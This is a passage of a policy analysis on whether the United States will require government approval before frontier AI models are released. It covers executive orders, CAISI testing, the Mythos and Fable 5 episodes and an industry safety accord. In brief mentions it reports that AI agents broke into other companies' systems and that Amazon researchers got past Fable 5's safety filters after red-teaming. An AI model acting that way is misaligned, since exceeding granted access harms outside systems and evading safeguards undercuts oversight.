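# Will the United States require government approval before frontier AI models are released by 2028?

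## How frontier models were released before 2026, and what would count as prior approval

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. Until the spring of 2026, each company decided when to release a new model to the public, and the federal government reacted afterwards, if at all. This arrangement can be called "ship-and-see". The opposite is prior approval, under which a company can't release a model until the government approves it, and the government can refuse. American law has long required prior approval for new medicines, but no federal statute requires it for AI models.

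In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review and disclaimed any licensing. Later that month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and officials asked OpenAI to hold back one. These actions didn't match the order's text, and people still argue over whether the United States already has prior approval, is moving toward it, or has only seen a few improvised interventions. They disagree partly about facts, but also in good part because they use "licensing", "vetting", "testing" and "approval" to mean quite different things.

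### Release practice from 2023 to May 2026

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary promises to President Biden's administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. The companies promised to red-team those models, which means having insiders and outsiders deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour, in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. They also promised to publish a report on each significant release.

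The companies did not promise to hold back a model that did badly in red-teaming. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, noted at the time that nothing in the text of the commitments tied red-team results to the decision to deploy. The text did not even say whether senior managers had to see those results before approving deployment. The White House presented the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations.

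Biden then introduced a binding but limited obligation. Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the largest models to report to the government (Federal Register, 2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

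The order required companies to report information but did not restrict releases. A company that had reported its plans, security measures and test results could have released the model the next day, even if the results were alarming. The order left approval for further study. It called for recommendations on regulating models that might help someone build biological or chemical weapons, and for a separate report on models whose weights anyone can download. In that report, the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting such weights, but recommended that the government keep the option of restricting later classes of model.

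Trump revoked the Biden order, including its reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He later confirmed the revocation in a letter to Congress, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

The testing agreements survived. They were memoranda that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release" and would offer feedback on possible safety improvements. The memoranda had no legal force, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced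 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that they did not provide for making test results public and did not cover the other frontier developers.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. On 5 May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the two older ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. The announcement mentioned "voluntary product improvements"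 as one result, but included no requirement that developers wait for a test before releasing a model.

The agreements are not public. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from the same month, noted that the administration had disclosed neither their details nor any controls it meant to impose based on test results. A private understanding about timing is therefore possible, but the center's small size makes a very ambitious arrangement less likely. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) cited a count by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, of about 30 staff and $30 million in total funding since 2024. An office that size can test many models to gather information, but giving every frontier release a timely and defensible yes or no is a much larger job. By late November 2026 the center had been renamed again,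 and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still described its agreements with developers as voluntary.

### Why Mythos changed the White House's view

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, describes a system able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability could help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and restricted them to security work. Government bodies had been among the outside testers, but Anthropic itself decided to limit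 the release, which its internal safety policy did not require, according to a footnote in the report.

Officials in Washington reacted quickly. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the White House. The administration was by then seeking wider access to Mythos for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Yet only weeks earlier the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models.

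Mythos threatened software that banks and federal agencies were already using, whereas earlier warnings about AI had mostly concerned possible future harms. A private company was also choosing who got to patch first. Officials could not treat the problem as limited to one company. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's capabilities and that Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up.

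The first real intervention was over who could use Mythos. Around 50 organisations had access, and Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported at second hand from Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. One reason was security. Another, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, was that officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic disputed this, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), but it did not go ahead with the expansion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had any legal standing in the matter and thought Anthropic was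 wise not to test this.

Axios, drawing on the New York Times, reported that officials were also discussing a more general measure, an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to have only first access to models, with no power to block their release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, went further on television. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports him as saying that future models that create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released to the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

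Taken literally, that is a demanding standard. A drug company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration and wait for an answer, which may be a refusal. Selling the drug without approval is illegal, and its competitors face the same rules. Scholars had already sketched such a system for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) urged the government to seriously consider approval regulation, but listed several preparations that should come before applying it to frontier models.

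Hassett's version was dropped within the month. CSIS reported that the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea. The order Trump signed on 2 June contained no licensing requirement. The comparison with drug approval is still useful because one can check for each feature of drug approval separately in whatever arrangement AI developers face.

### Six levels of control

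The possible arrangements can be ranked by how much power the government has over a release and, among the strongest, by how firmly the law secures that power.

| Level | Name | What happens to a finished model | Nearest American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer decides alone | The company releases it when it likes | The usual practice before 2023 |
| 1 | Voluntary testing | Officials may test it, but release need not await the result | The CAISI agreements of 2024 and May 2026 |
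| 2 | Notice and a fixed wait | The company gives notice, waits a set number of days, then may release it whatever officials think | The review of up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409, for companies that opt in |
| 3 | Approval in practice | The company holds it until officials assent, though no published rule requires this | What critics say began in June 2026 |
| 4 | Approval by binding executive rule | A published agency rule, resting on an existing statute, forbids release without assent | None for AI models in general |
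| 5 | Approval by statute | An act of Congress forbids release without assent | None for AI; new drugs elsewhere |

Biden's reporting duty is awkward to place on the ladder because it was binding, unlike any of the testing agreements, but gave the government no power over releases. It therefore belongs near the bottom, beside voluntary testing. The refusal to let Mythos spread was the reverse case, in which the government had real power over who got a model but no visible legal basis for it.

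An approval requirement bars a company from releasing a model until officials approve it, even if they never respond, whereas a notice requirement with a fixed wait lets the company release the model once the period ends, unless officials use some other power to stop it. The two can look similar from outside because both hold back a finished model while officials examine it.

Most of the present dispute is about approval in practice, which some writers call de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from late June, called the supposedly voluntary order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* judged the unpublished review procedure of August 2026 to be voluntary in name only. That a free-market think tank and a progressive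 one both describe de facto licensing is some evidence that it exists. But it doesn't establish that developers in general now wait for approval, which depends on what they do with their models.

An agency rule or a statute could require approval, and either would have the force of law. But an agency can write a rule only where Congress has already given it the power. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit scheme for AI models without either invoking an existing statute, which the June order does not do, or getting a new one. A later administration can also withdraw a rule without an act of Congress, which it would need to undo a statute. Here, "codification" means writing the approval requirement into a statute, and agency rules, which are weaker, should be counted separately.

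### Five tests for placing a regime

To find the level that a given arrangement has reached, one can put five questions to it.

1. Must the developer ask? A company that shares a model because it finds the testers useful is not asking permission. "Must" can rest on a rule, or on a well-founded expectation of trouble.
2. Does release wait for an answer? A wait that ends on a known date, answer or no answer, fails this test.
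3. Can the answer be no? A conditional reply counts as a no for as long as the condition stands. If officials agree to a limited preview for trusted partners (organisations allowed in early, chosen with government involvement) and object to broad release, meaning release to the general public or to all customers, they have refused broad release.
4. Does the arrangement cover all comparable developers? If one company has to wait while a rival ships an equally capable model unhindered, the government has intervened against a company. It has not changed the way frontier models reach the public.
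5. What follows release without approval? The consequence may be nothing, a penalty laid down in law, or something vaguer in between.

Vague consequences are the hardest to assess, and they matter most to whether approval is required in practice. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued in May that the government may not need a statute to obtain reviews across the industry, because it can make cooperation a condition of federal contracts. One reply, which Mowshowitz also quotes, was that Anthropic had fallen out badly with the Pentagon and carried on. Tillipman answered that the other companies had accepted the government's terms. Both points seem right. The government has real but limited leverage, and nobody outside the companies can see exactly how much it influenced a particular decision to delay a release.

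### One invented release

Suppose a fictional company, Corvid, finishes a frontier model in early 2027. On 1 March it gives CAISI a copy and plans to release the model to all customers on 1 April. On 24 March an official calls to ask for more time, and Corvid agrees. On 14 April officials say they don't object to forty trusted partners having the model, but want stronger safeguards against hacking before anyone else gets it. Corvid spends three weeks on the safeguards, and on 6 May the officials say they have no further concerns. Corvid releases the model to everyone on 8 May, 37 days behind schedule, although no published rule governed any of these steps.

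Corvid was not formally required to ask for approval. In practice it had to if its executives remembered June 2026 and concluded that releasing the model without asking would invite an order to withdraw it, but an outsider would want evidence of that reasoning, such as a statement to investors or a leaked memo. Corvid clearly waited for an answer, since it let its planned release date pass and released the model two days after officials cleared it. The officials could also refuse, and their reply of 14 April did refuse broad release for three weeks, until Corvid met a condition. The consequence of defying them is uncertain. There is no schedule of fines, but the Commerce Department has shown that it can use export-control law to force a model off the market.

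The remaining question is coverage, which one company's case cannot settle. If two rivals with comparable models had a similar wait that spring, the country has approval in practice, which is level 3. If a rival released an equally capable model on 20 April without contacting anyone, then the government intervened in Corvid's case and the general regime is still voluntary testing.

Small changes in the facts would change how this case is classified. If Corvid had waited thirty days under a standing schedule and released on 1 April with the government's tests unfinished, the case would be one of notice and a fixed wait. If Commerce had published a regulation in January forbidding release without its licence, the same six weeks of telephone calls would count as approval by executive rule. They would count as codification only if an act of Congress had imposed the requirement.

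In the real dispute over Mythos in the spring of 2026, Anthropic submitted its plan to the White House, waited for an answer, and complied when the White House said no. This was an early instance of the behaviour that makes up approval in practice, but it was much too narrow to count as an approval regime. The plan concerned the size of a limited preview, the reports describe no such restriction on any other developer, and no one knows what would have happened if Anthropic had gone ahead.

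### Two questions and two deadlines

"Will the United States require approval?" contains two questions, with different answers and probably very different odds. The first is whether the leading American developers will normally hold new frontier models until the government assents. Level 3 or higher counts as a yes, provided the requirement is actually in operation. The second is whether Congress will have enacted an approval requirement. Only level 5 counts as a yes here, and a binding agency rule is noted as a partial result.

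The legal question depends on when a law is enacted, and the practical one on whether developers hold finished models until the government agrees to their release, so the two can have different answers. Developers might wait for that agreement throughout 2027 even though Congress passes no bill. Or Congress might pass a law in 2028 that takes effect two years later, after the agency in charge has written its rules. The legal question would then resolve as yes while companies went on releasing models as before.

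"By 2028" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means before 1 January 2028, but many people use it to mean by the end of that year. In early December 2026, the first deadline is just under thirteen months away and the second just under twenty-five.

The choice of deadline matters more for legislation than the difference in months would imply. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 sits until January 2029. It has one year to pass an approval law under the strict deadline and nearly its full two-year term under the loose one, including the weeks after the November 2028 election, when Congress often passes large packages of unfinished business. The choice matters less for the presidency, since Trump's term runs to 20 January 2029, after both deadlines. Forecasts are therefore hard to compare unless their question and deadline are stated.

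### Observations that mislead

A delayed release is among the least reliable kinds of evidence that the government required prior approval. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking. The whole delay can't be attributed to the government, because Anthropic had said on the first day that it was choosing to hold Mythos back. But from about the end of April, the White House was also blocking a larger preview that Anthropic wanted. Measuring the government's effect requires comparing the actual release date with the date the company would have chosen on its own. Outsiders seldom know that date, so a company's announced schedule is unusually valuable when there is one.

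Early access can also be mistaken for approval. Tech Policy Press pointed out that when the National Security Agency secretly evaluates a model before its public release, the agency learns what the model can do, but the model still hasn't passed a safety review. In May the New York Times credited Britain with a system of review before release. Mowshowitz corrected it, noting that British testing is voluntary and that companies take part because they find it useful. CAISI's forty-odd evaluations could be misread in the same way. Whether a model can fail one matters more than how many CAISI has run, and Mowshowitz, who raised that question, said the tests had so far carried no consequences.

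Action against a single company is ambiguous for another reason. The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months before the forced withdrawal in June, and that feud may have contributed to the order, along with concerns about the models. If so, the order tells us little about how officials would treat a company they like. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the withdrawal as a sign of a broader licensing regime of the worst kind, arbitrary and applied after the fact. Axios' *AI+ Government*, also from June, described case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which is about equally consistent with a feud and with the early stages of a general regime. Only the treatment of other developers with comparable models can show which explanation is right. The motive behind a refusal matters less than whether the company complies. Officials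 turned down the Mythos expansion partly over computing capacity, which was perhaps not a safety judgement, but the company still obeyed.

A run of quick approvals does not prove that approval is a formality. Developers who expect a refusal may weaken a model, add safeguards or postpone it before they ask, which would leave a record of only approvals, just as if officials had no power to refuse. Distinguishing the two would require a case where the government objected and the company still wanted to go ahead. Such cases will be rare, because both sides have good reasons to settle privately.

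## What the executive orders, the unpublished framework and the industry accord require

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. His officials finished a review procedure under that order in August but have not published it. On 29 September Trump signed a second order, which mostly changes what the government calls the technology, and a short accord with six companies. On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines for the accord. None of the public texts requires government approval before a release. The unpublished procedure might, and it bears more directly on releases than anything the administration has made public since June.

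### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Most of the June order is about defending computer networks. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 30 days to strengthen military and civilian systems and to form a Treasury-led clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches. Only section 3 deals with the release of new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build a test and design a procedure based on it.

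The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials must also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't state the threshold or describe the tasks in the test. The director of the NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether each model meets the threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement.

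Because the threshold is secret, a developer can't tell on its own whether a model qualifies. It has to ask, or rely on whatever assessments officials choose to share. The test also measures only cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon would fall outside section 3.

The procedure is a "voluntary framework", and the order lists three things that developers "would be able to" do under it. They can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that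 should get better defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The 30 days run before partner access, not before broad release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described the arrangement as a month of "pre-publication access", which is fair shorthand but omits the partner stage. Suppose that Corvid, the fictional company from the previous section, wants its trusted partners to have a model on 1 April 2027. Under the order, the government would get it on 2 March at the earliest. Corvid could then release the model to the public the same day as its partners get it, on 1 June or never, because the order sets no minimum or maximum time between partner access and broad release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so Corvid could give the government the model on 27 March, five days ahead, and still be within the order's terms.

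The only finding the order provides for is that a model is covered, which brings the model into the early-access scheme without restricting its release. The order doesn't mention a pass mark, a report or a decision at the end of the 30 days. The wait makes more sense as a head start for defenders than as a test. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. If the government, and then banks and utilities, can run the model before the public can, they can repair the flaws before attackers have the same tool, and the clearinghouse can pass the patches on. This requires some delay, but nobody has to judge whether the model is fit for release.

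Officials come closest to having a say over release when they help pick the partners. The order has developers "collaborate" with the government on that choice but does not specify who decides if, for example, a developer wants 120 partners and officials will accept only 50. In a dispute of this kind that spring, the White House objected to a wider Mythos preview, and the company gave way.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development, publication, release or distribution of AI models. That wording is broad enough to cover every form of prior approval on the ladder that rests on a published rule, but it only governs how to read section 3. Officials can't cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but they can use any other law that gives them the power,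 and section 5 expressly leaves each department's existing legal authority intact. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order against the government in court, so a company could not win a case on the disclaimer alone. An export-control order that stops a release is therefore consistent with the wording of the executive order, even if it is hard to reconcile with the stated policy of refusing to stifle innovation.

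The Congressional Research Service pointed out that under a voluntary design, major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that companies that do join may get closer help from defence and civilian agencies, but may also face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

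### The draft that Trump called off

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, says he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. Trump said that day that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), by the newsletter writer binarybreakaway.

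The clearest change is in how long the government could have a model to itself. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days of early access, and Defense One gave the same figure. Under those drafts, Corvid, whose partners were due to get its model on 1 April, might have had to give it to the government on 1 January. The extra two months matter a good deal because OpenAI had a model as capable as Mythos within about a month of Mythos's announcement, so a developer could have lost its whole lead while the government was still looking at the model.

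It is less clear how much else changed. BGR called the signed order a "scaled-back version" of the draft that Trump rejected. But an editor's note on *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), a notice on the legal site Lawfare, described the signed text as "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, the day after the abandoned signing. Both accounts can be true, because changing 90 days to 30 leaves the rest of the text intact, and the 90-day figure may come from a draft older than the one Politico obtained.

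Either way, the quarrel in May was probably about the length and burden of a voluntary review. Hassett had talked on television about approval like that required for new drugs, but a draft nearly identical to the signed order can't have contained it. So the abandoned signing is poor evidence that Trump considered and rejected licensing. It is better evidence that a licensing order would be hard to get through this White House. If the reports about Sacks are right, one former adviser's objections were enough to stop a voluntary scheme on the day of the signing, and a mandatory one would have to get past the same people.

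### The August framework

The order required officials to have the voluntary framework ready by 1 August. The administration finalised it in August but has still not published the text. The Information reported in November 2026 that officials were refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

A public hacking benchmark would show developers how to train for the test and might show attackers which flaws the government worries about most, so the order classifies the benchmarking process. It does not require the framework to be classified. The framework is a procedure that sets out who contacts whom, when the clock starts and what happens when it stops, and officials could publish it without revealing any test questions.

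The framework implements section 3, so it presumably lets a developer ask for a designation, offer early access and discuss partners. The details that would distinguish a fixed wait from approval are still missing. If the NSA's tests are unfinished on day 30, it's unclear whether the developer may go ahead or officials can extend the period. It's also unclear whether the period restarts when the developer changes the model in response to a finding, and whether officials send an answer at the end and can refuse. Nor is it known whether a developer that joins may leave, whether it would face consequences for leaving, and whether all developers have the same terms.

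The word "voluntary" doesn't settle these questions, because a company can freely join an arrangement that then limits what it may do. Suppose participants in the framework agree not to give a covered model to partners until the government has finished its assessment. Officials could still truthfully call the framework voluntary, since no company had to join. They could also argue that it respects the disclaimer in section 3, because a promise a company chose to make is not a "mandatory governmental" requirement. Yet every company that joined would have to wait for the government's assent. If the framework instead allowed release on day 31 whatever the state of the tests, participants would only have to give notice and wait a fixed period.

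Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders also cannot check whether it treats companies equally. With a published schedule, anyone could see that one company had waited 20 days and another 70. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a long wait came from the framework's ordinary terms, a special demand by officials or the company's own caution. The Center for American Progress judged the framework voluntary only in name, which is a claim about pressure on the companies. It may be right, but publishing the text would not prove or refute the claim, since companies could fear the consequences of refusing even if every provision were voluntary.

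### The super intelligence order and the September accord

The order of 29 September changes official terminology and does not affect whether a company may release a model today. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that "Super Intelligence" becomes the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. This usage is much looser than that of researchers, who use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Only one provision might have legal effects later. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. If Congress or an agency adopted that definition, it could help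 decide which models a future rule covers.

The accord of the same day is a separate document, formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, both use that title.

Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The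 list of signatories differs from the list of companies that let CAISI test their models. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies whose testing agreements CAISI had announced by May.

The accord is under 400 words and makes four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). First, each company promises "robust internal controls" in areas that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls are to monitor what a model can do and whether it pursues the goals its developers intended, which is known as alignment. Second, the company will give its oversight staff enough authority to make sure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety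 pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That promise responded to recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Third, an independent external auditor will assess whether the controls work. Fourth, a committee of the company's board will review what the internal and external auditors report.

All four promises concern how a company supervises itself. None of the reported terms commits a company to submitting a model to officials before release, or to holding a model back when an auditor finds a failure. The 2023 commitments to Biden had much the same gap. The new accord does add an outside check and a reporting line to the board, which should make it harder for executives to ignore a warning from their own staff. But Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already promised some of these measures or were taking them in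 some form.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also welcomed working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei, who had just signed, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, thought the accord was in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

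The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." The steps are controls, audits and board committees. Even if Congress required all of them by statute, with heavy fines, a company could still release a model without asking the government. Such a statute would not count as codification of prior approval under the definitions used here.

Trump also said in September that he was considering a board of about ten people to watch over the industry, and that he would name an official to oversee the agreement. By December the administration had a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice chairs. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed dates with them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model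 safety’*, took the list from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

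Outsiders can check deadlines more easily than intentions, but a company can meet these deadlines without changing much. It meets the auditor deadline by hiring a firm, and that firm has no set date for finishing its work. A company may also hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards for the auditor to check. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the news site Semafor, pointed out that officials and companies hadn't finished defining the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. The pledges remain voluntary, and no deadline refers to the release of a model.

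### Who does the testing, and with what

The NSA has the leading role under the June order, since its director decides which models qualify. The order doesn't name CAISI, and section 3 gives only a consulting role to the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. So CAISI, the office with the longest public record of testing frontier models, has a secondary place in the scheme most likely to affect releases. Giving the NSA the lead makes some sense for a test of hacking ability, because the agency has long experience of offensive and defensive cyber work and can keep the benchmark secret.

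A presidential memorandum of 5 June also tells the NSA, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same memorandum directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff. The people who examine a new model therefore work for a part of government that also wants to use it. This gives them a reason to stay on good terms with developers and avoid delays, though being a large customer also makes it easier for the government to get what it wants from developers.

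The agencies have less money than these assignments suggest. The order relies on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the technical work, including the benchmark, would have. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. CAISI's $30 million is its total since 2024, or between $12 million and $21 million a year, depending on when in 2024 the count begins.

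As another rough measure, CAISI completed about two evaluations a month between its first agreements in August 2024 and early May 2026, for a total of forty-odd. Its staff of about 30 would have to do far more under an approval requirement. If three developers submitted models in the same month, each model would get about ten people, including managers, and each team would need a conclusion solid enough to justify stopping a product worth billions of dollars.

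Low capacity makes careful review difficult and a lawful, predictable approval system hard to build before 2028. It is much less of an obstacle to approval in practice, because an official can ask a company to wait with a few telephone calls and without testing anything. A small office might even cause longer waits, since models would queue for its attention and companies afraid to release without an answer would hold theirs back.

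Under the accord, developers hire private firms to audit whether their controls work, which need not involve testing each new model. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The reported terms don't provide for sending the reports to the NSA or CAISI, so the audits increase the country's capacity to check AI companies but not the government's capacity to decide on releases.

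### Placing the documents on the six levels

| Document | Must release wait for assent? | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of May 2026, never signed | Probably not; up to 90 days of government access | 2 at most |
| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | No; up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model | 2 at most for a company that opts in, 0 for one that doesn't |
| August framework | Officially voluntary; terms unpublished | 1 or 2 by its official description; 3 is possible |
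| Super intelligence order | No; it concerns terminology | None |
| September accord and its deadlines | No; companies supervise themselves | 0 |

The draft and the signed order share a level because the wait ends under both, even though one wait is longer. Even that level is generous for the signed order, because its fixed period covers only the time before trusted partners get the model. Section 3 doesn't say when a company that skipped the partner stage could release to everyone.

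The ladder measures only the government's power over a release. The accord is therefore at the bottom, below the testing agreements that CAISI signed in May, even though the president signed it and the companies have deadlines to meet. A company with a strict auditor and an alert board may well be safer than one that only lets CAISI test its models, but it still decides alone when to release a model.

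These placements are more reliable on whether the law requires approval than on whether developers need it in practice. A statute or binding agency rule forbidding release without approval would appear in the public record, and neither the June order nor the accord is one, so the documents are good evidence that the law does not require approval as of early December 2026. They are weak evidence about what happens in practice. The order could have little effect if few developers offer their models for review, or developers could treat the voluntary review as compulsory because they have seen what officials can do under other powers. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at the order together with the administration's other actions, and at their effect on whether companies comply. It had in mind the Commerce Department's use of export controls, a power that section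 3 does not touch, to make Anthropic withdraw two models ten days after Trump signed the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement.

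## The two government interventions of June 2026

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order that disclaimed licensing. The two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has few limits on hacking work and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. When a Fable user asked about cybersecurity, chemistry or biology, filters sent the request to an older and weaker model (Uren, 2026, *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*). The safety of the public release depended on those filters, because anyone who got past all of them would have had Mythos 5.

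Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the filters before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, though Anthropic had warned that someone probably would in time.

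Anthropic had also told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that within days Anthropic was making the stronger claim that the government had explicitly approved Fable's deployment. Officials' silence is normal under voluntary testing, but explicit approval would mean that the government's consent protected Anthropic for only three days.

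Amazon's researchers then got around some of the filters. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported. Early on Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, without success. The rest of the day went as follows, in Eastern time:

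- 1:00 pm: Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down.
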